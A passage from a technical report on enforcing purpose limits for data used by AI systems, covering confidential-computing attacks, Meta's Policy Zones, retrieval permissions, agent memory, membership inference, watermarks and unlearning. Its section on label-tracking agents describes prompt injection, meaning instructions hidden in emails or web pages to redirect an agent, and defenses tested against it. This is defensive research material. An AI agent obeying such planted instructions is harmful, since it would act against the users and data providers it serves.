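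Other attacks need no physical access. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that someone who controls an AMD server's start-up software can read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists firmware fixes, released in November and December 2025, for its main server processors. It also gives the version numbers that should appear in a patched machine's attestation report, so the hospital group could refuse to send keys to unpatched machines.

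That check is not always reliable. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attacker starts from outdated firmware and extracts the secret that the chip uses to derive its attestation keys. With that secret, the attacker can make an outdated machine appear up to date. The hospital group may be better off excluding that generation of processors.

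An attacker may also learn what is in an environment without breaking its encryption. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) built TDXRay, a tool that reconstructs users' prompts on Intel machines by observing which parts of memory a program uses. Before a language model can process text, software looks up each word or part of a word in a table, and the pattern of lookups reveals the text. The lookup happens on the main processor, so protecting the GPU does not help. Images do not pass through this table, so the leak could expose a doctor's written question about an X-ray but not the X-ray itself. A less revealing lookup method can prevent this particular leak.

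According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 GPU does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, but the next generation encrypts both.

Attested key release still seems the better choice for the live X-rays, provided an independent cloud provider runs the machines. Exploiting most of its known weaknesses requires control of the server, whereas the company could get around non-transferable examples with a file it already has.

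### Whether this enforces purpose limitation

Wang and colleagues present their method as a way to enforce purpose limitation. They write that the EU's AI Act, the US AI Action Plan and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework "all enforce" the principle, but they do not cite a provision in any of them. The statement goes too far:

- **The AI Act** makes developers of high-risk systems document purposes, but the limit on reusing personal data comes from the GDPR.
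- **The AI Action Plan**, published in July 2025, sets out policies for the US government to pursue. It does not impose a general rule on companies that receive data.
- **The Frontier Safety Framework** is a company's voluntary policy on severe risks from powerful models, such as help with cyberattacks. It does not tell providers or receivers what they may use data for.

Non-transferable examples control which model can read an X-ray, but they don't control how the model's output is used. If the company ran the triage model on a recoded X-ray and sold the result to an insurer, it would break the agreement even though the technique had worked as intended. The problem is greater with a general-purpose model, because the same model can serve many purposes.

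The table shows how the three inference methods would handle four misuses of the live X-rays, assuming that the hardware and encryption remain secure.

| Misuse | Non-transferable examples | Attested key release | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief runs another model on a stolen file | Prevented unless the thief estimates the directions | Prevented | Prevented |
| The company trains a fracture model | Not prevented | Prevented if the approved software cannot train models or export images | Prevented |
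| The company sells triage results to an insurer | Not prevented | Prevented if the software encrypts results for the hospital group | Prevented |
| A hospital employee passes results to an insurer | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |

Attested key release can cover more of the purpose because the policy can approve a whole program, including where its results go. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed example, a system Google uses to study how people use AI tools. Each user's device encrypts its data and attaches a policy listing the programs that may process it and the order in which they run. A key service, which also runs in a protected environment, gives keys only to those programs. A language model can summarise each user's data inside the protected environment, and Google's analysts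 receive only anonymised totals. An earlier version, described in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), could also limit how many times a program used the data.

Outsiders can check the approved programs in a public log, but they cannot verify that Google deletes data on time. The system also does not yet prevent the kind of leak that TDXRay exploits.

The policy also leaves out the exact analysis that the system runs on each user's data before adding up the totals. Cheu and colleagues explain that the privacy guarantee does not depend on this analysis. The purpose does depend on it, because an analyst could apparently switch from asking which features confuse users to asking which illnesses they mention, under the same policy and with equally anonymous results.

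A policy for the live X-rays would therefore have to specify both the model and what it may calculate. It could approve one program that accepts a chest X-ray, calculates only a pneumonia score, encrypts the score for the hospital group and erases the image. Once a radiologist opens the score, anyone who can see it can write it down.

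## Enforcing limits inside the receiver's systems

Attestation can restrict data to one approved program, but most organisations process data with many programs, and engineers change them constantly. To keep data within its purpose, a receiver also needs controls that work as the data moves between ordinary systems.

### Why access lists are not enough

The usual control is an access list, which specifies who may open a file or table. Suppose the company lets only its triage team open the 200,000 training X-rays. An engineer on that team measures the ribs and lungs in each image to check its quality, and saves the measurements in a shared table. Another team then uses the table to train the fracture model. Nobody opened a file without permission, but the company has broken its agreement because the access list did not cover data derived from the X-rays.

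Meta tried to limit what data was used for with access lists and with checks inside individual programs. Access lists could enforce a purpose only if each dataset had just one, so Meta had to physically separate data for different purposes. The checks needed frequent, exhaustive audits as the code changed. Meta also mapped data lineage, meaning which datasets came from which others. Such a map would show that the measurements came from the X-rays, but engineers would still have to audit the tables one by one.

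Meta found that these methods could work on a small scale but not for requirements that crossed dozens of its systems. The company in the X-ray example has one restricted dataset and one permitted model, so it could keep the images in a separate account that runs only the triage programs. It probably needs nothing more elaborate until it takes data from many providers.

### Information flow control

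Information flow control labels data, carries the label to everything derived from it, and blocks flows the label forbids. Computer scientists developed the theory in the 1970s, mainly to keep secrets from people who should not have them, but it can also be used to limit the purposes data is used for.

Its main rule is that derived data must be at least as restricted as its sources. If *P*(*x*) is the set of purposes permitted for a dataset *x*, and a program makes *y* from *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*n*</sub>, then

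*P*(*y*) ⊆ *P*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) ∩ … ∩ *P*(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>).

Under this rule, the table of measurements would have inherited the X-rays' label, and the software would have stopped the second team from training on it.

### Meta's Policy Zones

Meta built a system called Policy Zones on this principle. It governs data about Meta's own users, and almost everything known about it comes from Meta.

Meta explains the system with an example about messaging data, such as when a message was delivered, but not what the message contained:

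1. **Label the data.** An engineer attaches the label MESSAGING_DATA to the program that records the delivery times. A central configuration lists the purposes that the label allows. Every queue or table that receives the data must carry the same label.
2. **Parse the query.** An analyst writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, to count how many messages each user sends per day. A parser works out which tables the query reads, which it writes to and how it transforms the data.
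3. **Check the policy.** A policy service collects the limits on all the source tables and compares them with the purpose of the query. It also checks that the output table has the right labels. For some data, it confirms that the program has checked users' consent.
4. **Sign a token.** If the query passes, the policy service issues a cryptographically signed token that records the decision.
5. **Check the token at access.** The token travels with the query to the service that guards the tables, which makes a final check before it gives access.

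The service in the last step used to receive separate requests to read one table and write to another, with no indication that data was moving between them. The token provides that information.

Training follows similar rules. Each training workflow has a declared "model type", Meta's term for the business purpose of the work. The type for a messaging spam filter, for example, carries the MESSAGING_DATA label. A workflow takes on the labels of the data it reads and passes them to everything it produces, including the finished model. Any workflow that later loads that model for further training should take on the labels too. In the X-ray example, this could stop an engineer from starting the fracture model with the triage model's parameters, even if the engineer never opened an X-ray.

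Meta applies the same check to data from its AI glasses, which answer questions about what the wearer sees. According to Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025), software traces each interaction through web servers, logs, model calls and training. A training job starts only if its purpose is allowed for every dataset it uses.

These checks rely on engineers describing their work honestly. Policy Zones checks the declared purpose and the datasets, not the individual rows or what the model does afterwards. Engineers can also override the labels that the system infers for a workflow. An engineer could apparently get an advertising model past the checks by declaring it as a spam filter.

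Meta reports that Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets, analyses tens of millions of data flows a day and performs trillions of consent checks an hour. A single flow may be subject to hundreds of requirements. These figures are good evidence that a very large company can run such checks at this scale. They do not show how accurate the checks are, and Meta's descriptions of the system do not give the share of forbidden flows that it misses.

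### Labels that spread too far

Labels tend to spread to data that does not need them. If a query reads the X-ray table only to count its rows for a storage bill, the bill inherits the X-rays' label. Meta calls this label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels become useless.

Meta deals with label creep through reclassification, the controlled removal of a label. An engineer may reclassify a flow if the restricted data is not actually used or passed on, as with the storage bill. Each label has its own rules for reclassification, which may require a review by human experts or a recognised privacy technique. Meta also restricts who can create, attach or remove labels. A mistaken reclassification can still do a lot of damage, because everything made from the reclassified table also escapes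 the limit.

It can also be a mistake to remove a purpose label because a privacy technique has been applied. For some labels, Meta accepts differential privacy as a reason for removal. This technique adds random noise so that results reveal very little about any one person. Adding noise to statistics from the X-rays would protect individual patients, but an insurer could still use the statistics to set prices.

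The first label also has to be right. Meta's *Privacy Aware Infrastructure in the AI Native Era* (2026) gives the example of a column called "age", which is personal data if it contains people's ages but not if it records how long a computer should keep a temporary file. Meta uses language models to help classify data because manual review cannot keep up.

### What Meta tried that did not work

Marsala (2025), in *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, describes three approaches that Meta adopted and later had to redesign:

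- passing policies automatically from one service to the next, through all of Meta's software
- using a single policy for every purpose requirement
- running all the checks at the data stores, at one point that covers every program requesting data.

All three seemed sound and helped Meta build the system faster. Meta's engineers had similar trouble with a single, all-inclusive label format. When data under several requirements was combined, the labels conflicted in ways that were hard to resolve. Meta switched to simple labels with separate rules for each requirement. It also gave up a more expressive policy language because engineers struggled to understand why the system had blocked their work. The third approach may have failed because a data store can identify which program is requesting data but not where the data will go next.

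Programs in general-purpose languages are harder to analyse than SQL queries, so Meta still keeps some of these programs' data in separate silos. A new requirement starts in a logging mode, which records violations without blocking them, while engineers fix existing programs. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025), a talk abstract, still lists label creep and reclassification among the system's challenges.

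### When a model has many sources

A model trained on several datasets is derived from all of them, so the receiver may use it only for purposes that every provider permits.

| Provider | Purposes it permits | Purposes left for the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | triage, research | triage, research |
| B | research, spam filtering | research |
| C | research | research |
| D | triage | none |

Once the receiver adds provider D's data, it is not allowed to use the model for any purpose, even though each provider permitted at least one. Adding a provider can never widen the set of permitted purposes. If each of 50 providers had an independent 90% chance of permitting research, the chance that all of them permitted it would be about 0.5%.

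The same calculation can also determine who may use a model. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that a fine-tuned model should inherit the access lists of its training data. In effect, only people allowed to read all of that data could use the model.

The receiver can respond in several ways:

- **Train separate models.** A research model could use data from A, B and C, and a triage model could use data from A and D. This respects every limit, but the receiver pays for two training runs and each model learns from less data.
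- **Use adapters.** An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes how a shared base model behaves. The receiver could train one adapter for research and another for triage.
- **Exclude a provider.** Without D's data, the receiver may use the model for research.
- **Renegotiate.** The receiver could ask D to permit research, probably for a higher price.

Adapters cost less than separate models, but the base model must contain only data that permits every purpose. If the receiver combines two adapters, it must again work out which purposes both allow. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) proposed a similar design, a model made of several "experts", each trained only on documents that a particular security clearance allows. An adapter may also reveal its training data. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review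 of 118 studies on protecting retrieval systems, lists adapter parameters among the places from which an attacker might reconstruct documents.

Excluding D is the simplest choice if the receiver wants only a research model. If it wants both models, training them separately is easier to defend than using adapters, because an auditor can check each model's list of datasets. The receiver should work out which uses all the datasets permit before training, because removing D's data afterwards would normally mean retraining the model.

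*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests softer labels, which would estimate how much information each output carries from each source. These could reduce label creep when the aim is secrecy, since a very small leak may do no harm. They are less suited to purpose limitation, because a provider that forbids a use usually hasn't agreed to even a small amount of it.

### From the prompt to the retrieved document

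Inference data can pass through just as many systems as training data. Suppose the company also runs a chat assistant for the hospital group's doctors, under a contract that allows it to use their data only for treating patients. A doctor uploads an X-ray and asks whether the patient has got worse since last year.

The assistant's software can label the prompt as soon as it arrives, based on the doctor's account and the contract. But if the doctor pastes in text from somewhere else, such as a research dataset whose terms forbid this use, the software would mislabel it as an ordinary clinical question.

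The assistant then searches for last year's report. A retrieval system should check permissions before it passes documents to the model, and preferably before it ranks them. In one study reviewed by Liu and colleagues, systems that retrieved documents first and filtered them afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. In another, enforcing permissions inside the database cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The starting rates differ too much to compare the studies directly, but both results support checking permissions early.

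*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested an early check on 105 synthetic documents, mostly clinical. A simple program without a language model decided whether each of 24 people could receive each document. To receive a patient's record, a doctor needed both a permitted role and an assignment to that patient. The wording of the request did not affect the decision. The program followed its policy in all 2,520 cases, which shows that it worked as designed but not that the policy was good.

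The results were much worse when language models wrote the labels. Thornton and colleagues tried seven configurations of six models. The models chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of the documents, but the right list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. With these labels, the program wrongly released a document 9 to 64 times in the 2,520 cases and wrongly withheld a document 26 to 100 times. When the models labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 decisions changed.

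One person wrote all the reference labels, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements, but that does not explain why each model's own answers were inconsistent. Models released since then would face the same difficulty, because a medical report does not usually list which roles the hospital allows to read it. A language model could suggest how sensitive a document is, while someone at the hospital decides who may receive it.

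Missing labels can also expose protected text. In experiments, Liu and colleagues removed 12.5% of the labels and let the system treat unlabelled documents as open. Models copied protected text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. The system should withhold unlabelled documents instead.

Even a correct label has no effect if the software doesn't enforce it. In January 2026, customers reported that Microsoft's Copilot Chat was summarising emails that their labels should have blocked it from using. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation that a "code issue" let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft started to release a fix in February, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. The bug was a failure of purpose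 limitation because the labels were meant to stop software from using the emails in this way, even for people who could read them. It did not necessarily reveal a secret to anyone, since people can normally read their own sent emails.

Most retrieval systems check only who is asking. *AGL-1* (2026) argues that they should also check whether that person may use the document for the stated purpose, and should record the reason for each decision. For example, a doctor may read a patient's report from last year to treat that patient, but not to write a marketing brochure. The system still relies on the doctor to state the purpose truthfully. Liu and colleagues found that only 16 of the 118 studies they reviewed considered misuse by authorised users, the people whom purpose limits are meant to restrain.

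Filtering a model's answers is not enough to keep protected information from leaking. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed phrases copied from protected documents. It blocked long passages, but an attacker who could ask three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model.

### Tool results and label-tracking agents

The assistant may also need to query the hospital group's database for test results. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends three checks outside the language model: whether the user may ask about this patient, whether they may use this part of the database, and whether the system should hide particular fields. These checks should come before the query runs. They can fail if the assistant confuses two patients with the same name, or if it combines a permitted result with other data and sends both to the wrong place.

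A label-tracking agent is designed to prevent the second kind of failure. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one called FIDES, built at Microsoft. Each piece of data has a label listing who may read it. If one document is open to Anna, Ben and Carla, and another to Ben, Carla and David, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Before the agent sends an email, a separate program checks that every recipient may read its contents.

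Anything in a language model's input can affect its output, so reading one restricted document could place all of an agent's later work under the same restrictions. FIDES avoids this by storing the document outside the conversation and giving the model only a name for it. The agent can forward the document without reading it. It can also ask a second, isolated model a question about the document and accept only a limited answer, such as yes or no.

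These labels could list permitted purposes as easily as permitted readers. If a lab result may be used only for treatment, and an appointment record for treatment or billing, a note based on both could be used only for treatment. However, the published tests mainly cover prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in an email or web page. They use a second kind of label that marks whether data comes from a trusted source.

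On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with such attacks built in, FIDES stopped every attack when its policies were on. It also completed 8% to 16% more tasks than a simpler label-tracking agent, depending on the language model. However, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier label-tracking systems completed up to 30% fewer tasks than agents without such controls.

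Kolluri and colleagues reduced this problem by telling the agent about the labels and policies so that it could plan around them. Without human help, their agent completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES. It also needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals. For instance, a user could approve an email containing ten jobs once instead of approving each job. They did not let users lift confidentiality labels in the same way, because whether it is right to release private information depends on the situation. The same is true of purpose limits, so a doctor who approves one use of a test result should not be treated as having approved all the others.

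Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, tested an agent that keeps labels on stored results from one request to the next and plans every step before it sees any outside data. Attacks succeeded in 0% of tests with single requests and 0.2% of tests with several linked requests. But turning on the label checks cut the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0% for single requests and from 62.5% to 35.3% for linked requests. Most of the loss came from rules that stopped untrusted data from influencing important actions. An agent that tracked only purposes might therefore lose much less, but none of these tests measured that.

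Label tracking also misses indirect flows. If an agent books an appointment at an HIV clinic only when a patient's test is positive, the booking reveals the result even though the agent copied nothing from the test. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because blocking every indirect flow would make most agents useless.

### Caches and memory

The assistant may store the doctor's question and its answer in a temporary cache to avoid repeating work. The cache should delete each entry after a set retention period and check permissions again before reusing an answer. Without that check, a second doctor who asks the same question could receive an answer based on documents that only the first doctor was allowed to read.

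Deleting a document may not remove all of its data, because many search systems also store embeddings of documents, and some only mark an embedding as deleted until they rebuild the index. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which an attacker could partly reconstruct text from these leftover embeddings. Changing the encryption keys regularly cut the attacker's score from 0.207 to zero. The same attack barely worked on clinical notes even without protection, but only because the attacker's software handled medical language poorly, so a hospital should not rely on that result.

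Long-term memory carries more risk because an agent may use a fact months later in a different conversation. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), Sibo Liu proposes attaching to each memory a list of the people who were present when the agent learned it. When the agent combines memories into a summary, it can write a separate summary for each audience, restrict one summary to people who may see all its sources, get explicit permission to share a particular item more widely, or store nothing. These options are similar to those for a model with many sources.

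The test used 10,000 simulated histories of conversations between several people. With audience lists, none of the 200,000 inputs that the agent assembled for its language model contained a forbidden memory. Without them, 82% did. The lists also helped the agent find more of the memories it was allowed to use, because forbidden ones no longer crowded them out. These results depend on the system identifying everyone correctly and checking every route from memory to the model.

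An agent may also store a permission in its memory and later get it wrong. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested a filter that kept a stored permission only if it came from someone entitled to give it. The filtered memory still authorised 149 of 2,772 forbidden requests (5.4%). The records could name the right person but misstate what that person had allowed, for how long, or whether they had withdrawn it. If the hospital group lets the assistant use a patient's records until Friday, that permission should be kept in a policy database, and the assistant should look it up each time.

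### Logs, human review and later training

Logs record what the assistant did, so that engineers can find faults and auditors can find breaches. The company can label logs, restrict who reads them and delete them after a fixed period. Carelessness often puts restricted data in the wrong log. Meta gives the hypothetical example of a web request that writes restricted data to two logs, only one of which should receive it. Meta's Policy Zones system flags both. An engineer then labels the permitted log and stops the request from writing the data to the other. A company without such a system might not know that the other log contained patients' data.

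Staff may read some conversations to check the assistant's quality. The company can remove names, limit which conversations reviewers see and record each viewing. But software cannot label what a reviewer remembers, so if a reviewer writes a test question based on the doctor's case, the question enters the company's systems as a new document with no label.

Any of these copies could end up in later training. A check like Meta's, which blocks a training job unless its purpose is permitted for every dataset, is the last chance to prevent this. It works only if the copies still have their labels, and it would not catch the reviewer's test question.

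The receiver also decides what the check allows. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023), for instance, states that the company may train on messages people share with its AI features, and Meta's software can enforce only the limits the company has set. In the X-ray example, someone at the company could add fracture detection to the central list of permitted purposes. Every later check would then pass, and the hospital group would see no change from outside.

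## Finding breaches and putting them right

The hospital group's best evidence of a breach would be the company's training records, which the contract's audit clause lets it inspect. But a company that breaks the agreement may also leave a training run out of its records. A publisher whose pages end up in a web-scraped dataset usually has no audit rights, so it has to rely on checking the licences on whatever others have built from its data, testing finished models, and reading what developers disclose.

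### Tracing terms through the supply chain

Many developers build models from Hugging Face into applications and publish the code on GitHub. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and compared the licence labels at each step.

In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three items had no declared licence. The owner of an unlicensed work normally keeps all rights in it, but 88.8% of the chains that began with an unlicensed dataset led to a model with a definite licence. For example, 1,656 applications use a small language model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has a permissive licence (one that allows almost any use). Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three require anything derived from them to keep the same terms.

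Restrictions rarely survived even when all three items had a licence. Permissive terms lasted from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, compared with under 7% for every restrictive category. Behavioural-use clauses mostly disappeared at the last step. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence with such clauses, but 314 of the 321 licensed applications built on it had dropped them. The 95.1% figure partly reflects that developers tend to give their own work a permissive licence whatever they built it from, so matching licences do not show that anyone passed the terms on.

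A lost label does not prove a breach either. Courts have not settled whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it, and the study compared labels, not licences. Often there is no licence text to compare. A February audit by Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 96.5% of datasets and 95.8% of models with permissive labels lacked the full licence text. Of 58 models trained on datasets that had both the text and a copyright notice, only 16 kept the notice.

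Both studies cover a small part of the field, because only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets. A company that secretly trained a fracture model on the hospital group's X-rays would probably not list them. Tracing is more useful for finding careless breaches, which come from relatively few datasets. The top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model gained a licence that its dataset lacked.

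### Testing a model for one record

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models usually predict their training examples slightly better than new ones, so the simplest test flags a record if the model's error on it is low. Stronger tests compare the model with reference models, some trained with the record and some without it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the technique and showed that it could work on models trained on hospital discharge records.

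All these tests assume that the provider knows how the model would have treated the record without training on it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured how well a test can do when this is nearly true. They trained more than 4,000 small language models, so they had reference models of the same design and knew exactly which records each had been trained on. Under realistic training conditions, the test scored below 0.7, while guessing scores 0.5. Half of the records tested had been used in training, but 287 of the 1,000 that the test flagged most confidently had not. For many records, the test's result could change with the random order of the training data.

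A provider usually cannot train reference models, so it has to use weaker tests. In one comparison from *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), the best standard test identified 17.5% of training records while wrongly flagging 10% of records that were not used in training.

Suppose the hospital group also lent the company 10,000 written X-ray reports, and the company secretly used 1,000 of them to fine-tune a chatbot. If the hospital group runs that test on every report, it should get roughly these results:

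| | Used in training | Not used | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the test | 175 | 900 | 1,075 |

The chance that the company used a flagged report is

(0.1 × 0.175) / (0.1 × 0.175 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.16.

About five in six accusations would therefore be wrong, even though the company did break the agreement. If the company had used half of the reports, the chance that an accusation was right would rise to 64%, which is still weak evidence that it used any particular report.

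The company could also challenge the test itself by showing a court that it flags similar reports the company never had. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that these tests often flag records that merely resemble a training record.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. To give a test's false-positive rate, the accuser must know how the same model would behave if the developer had left the record out, and nobody outside the company can retrain the model to find out. Some researchers use newer documents for comparison, since the model cannot have trained on them, but these also mention newer events, which could explain why the model responds to them differently. Comparing published text with unpublished drafts is also unreliable. A model that had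 never trained on the Harry Potter books would still give the name "Harry Potter" a higher probability than a rejected alternative, because so many web pages mention him.

### Testing for a whole dataset

Test results that are weak evidence individually can be stronger evidence together. If the company had used none of the 10,000 reports, a test with a 10% false-positive rate should flag about 1,000 of them, and chance alone would rarely move that figure by more than 60. A total of 1,075 flags would therefore suggest that the company had used some of the reports. But this assumes that the false-positive rate on these reports is exactly 10%. If the true rate is 10.75%, the test would flag about 1,075 reports even if the company had used none of them.

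Dataset inference tries to avoid this problem by comparing the suspect records with similar ones that the receiver has never had:

1. Score every record in both sets with several membership tests.
2. Use some of the records to learn how best to combine the scores.
3. On the remaining records, check whether the suspect set scores higher than chance would explain.

The comparison works only if the receiver's access is the only difference between the two sets. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three dataset-level tests on 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases (60%). With well-matched sets, dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases. It did much worse on OLMo 2, a language model with published training data. It wrongly reported training on two benchmarks in all six cases, probably because their practice and test questions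 differ slightly. The opposite error was more common with medical models, where dataset inference missed one set of exam questions in all seven models trained on it.

Matched sets are hard to assemble afterwards. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) shows that even random blog posts by the same author can differ enough to mislead the test, and proposes generating a synthetic comparison set instead. When Zarzecki and colleagues tried this with 2,000 documents per dataset, the results were right in only 12 of 32 cases, fewer than the 16 expected by chance. When nearly all the data was available to train the generator, the results were right in 23 cases.

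The hospital group can solve the problem before it releases anything. It could choose some patients at random, keep all their X-rays on its own servers, and give the company the rest. The two sets would then differ only by chance. Choosing patients rather than individual X-rays prevents one person's images from ending up in both sets. Because the images are private, they also wouldn't influence anyone else's data, which answers the objection about Harry Potter.

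The hospital group would also normally need the probabilities behind the model's answers to use dataset inference, and many commercial services do not show them. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a version that needs only the answers, but it wrongly flagged 2 of 20 models in one set of tests and 3 of 20 in another, even with matched data. That error rate is too high for a court case, although a positive result might justify asking for an audit.

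*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for whether a model trained on a dataset. It uses random strings already in the text, such as shortened web addresses and the codes that identify versions of software. For each real string, the researchers generate 127 others in the same format. A model that never trained on the real string should not, on average, rate it as more likely than the others. With 100 real strings per dataset, the test detected training in all 31 cases where it had happened and raised no false alarm in the other seven. Seven cases are too few to measure a false-positive rate, but because the real strings were generated at random, that rate has a mathematical limit, provided the generated strings match their format exactly. A difference in capital letters was enough to cause false alarms.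 The method suits code better than medical reports, because hospitals usually remove identifiers before sharing reports.

### Planting markers before release

A provider can also add its own random marker to the data. It picks one from a large set of possible markers and keeps the rest secret. Later it ranks all of them by how familiar they seem to the model. If the model never trained on the chosen marker, directly or indirectly, the chance that the marker ranks among the top *k* is at most

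*k* / |*X*|,

where |*X*| is the number of possible markers. If the real marker comes first out of 1,000, the false-positive rate is at most 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues regard this as sound evidence because the provider made the random choice itself, so it does not need to retrain the model. The marker must carry no useful information, or other people might repeat it.

Researchers have tried several kinds of marker in text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-part marker made of invisible characters hidden between words. To check a model, the data provider enters the first part and sees whether the model produces the second. With 40 to 60 marked documents in a fine-tuning set of 1,000, this method detected 29 of 30 markers with no false alarms. Ordinary data cleaning did not remove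 the characters, but a developer who knew about them could delete them with a simple filter.

A marker made of ordinary words is harder to filter out. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) secretly choose 250 pairs of words and lightly edit a dataset so that the words in each pair appear together more often. They then check whether the pairs also appear together more often in the model's writing. They detected the marker in 58 of 60 runs, with a false-positive limit of 5%. When the marked text made up only 0.7% of the fine-tuning data, they could still detect it in the two larger models but not in the two smaller ones. The drawback for medical text is that the edits can change its meaning. A language model judge found that they preserved the correct answer in 96% of questions from one benchmark, but a hospital could not accept a changed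 meaning in one report out of 25. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) describes a method that plants documents about invented facts, which a hospital would find even less acceptable.

A marker can survive further training. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) reports that its watermark remained easy to detect after a model had trained on 2.94 million unmarked examples. However, Huang and colleagues detected that watermark in only 36 of 60 runs on their smaller datasets. Both studies tested fine-tuning, so their results do not establish that a small marked dataset would leave a trace in a general-purpose model trained from scratch.

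Images can carry markers too. In *Radioactive Data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) made slight changes to photographs and could detect with high confidence that a model had been trained on them, when only 1% of the training images were marked. The hospital group would have to check that such changes did not make the triage model less accurate.

The hospital group would also have to decide which model to test. The company had permission to train the triage model on the images, so finding the marker there would not show a breach. Finding it in a fracture model would be strong evidence of one, whether the company had reused the images or started from the triage model's parameters. Testing is simpler for the live X-rays, because the company may not train any model on them. The hospital group could mix marked images of invented patients into the live X-rays, and a trace of those markers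 in any model would point to a breach. Giving each receiver a different marker would also help show who had misused or leaked the data.

### What developers must disclose

Testing is easier for a provider that knows where to look. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then. In the European Commission's template, developers name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content, though smaller companies may list fewer. Developers must also disclose whether they trained on what users typed into their products.

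A newspaper might find its website on such a list and then test the model or ask a lawyer to write to the developer. A small publisher outside the top 10% would not be named. A provider that licensed its data would also learn little, because the template covers only whether the developer has licensing agreements, not what each one permits. Li and colleagues doubt that the summaries are detailed enough for rights holders to enforce their rights.

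California's training-data law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI offered to people in the state. Developers must post a high-level description of their datasets, including the sources or owners, whether they bought or licensed the data, whether it contains personal information, and how it serves the system's intended purpose. This comes closer to purpose limitation than the EU summary does. But the developer describes its own purpose, so a reader cannot compare it with the one the data provider agreed to. The law also sets no penalty of its own.

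Neither law would help the hospital group. The triage and fracture models sort images, so they are not general-purpose models or generative AI.

### Removing what a model has learned

Once a provider has established a breach, the receiver can at least delete the data to prevent further misuse, while keeping its training records and a copy of the model in case of a dispute. But deleting the data does not change the model that was trained on it.

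Retraining the model without the data is the most reliable remedy. For a fracture model, this might take the company a few days of computing. It would take far more for a large general-purpose model, especially if the developer had used the data early in training. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that reduces the retraining needed. The developer splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers by vote. After a deletion, the developer retrains only the affected models. If a receiver kept each provider's data in its own part, it could remove a provider's data by removing one model. The receiver has to plan for this before training, and each model is trained on less data.

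Other methods of machine unlearning adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. They are much cheaper than retraining but considerably less reliable:

- Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, tested eight methods on language models that had learned from books and news articles. Most reduced the models' ability to repeat or discuss the text, but only one avoided severe leaks about which texts had been in the training data. The methods often made the models worse at other tasks and struggled with large or repeated removals.
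- *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, when the methods also tried to preserve general ability. After the researchers compressed the models by storing each parameter less precisely, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%.
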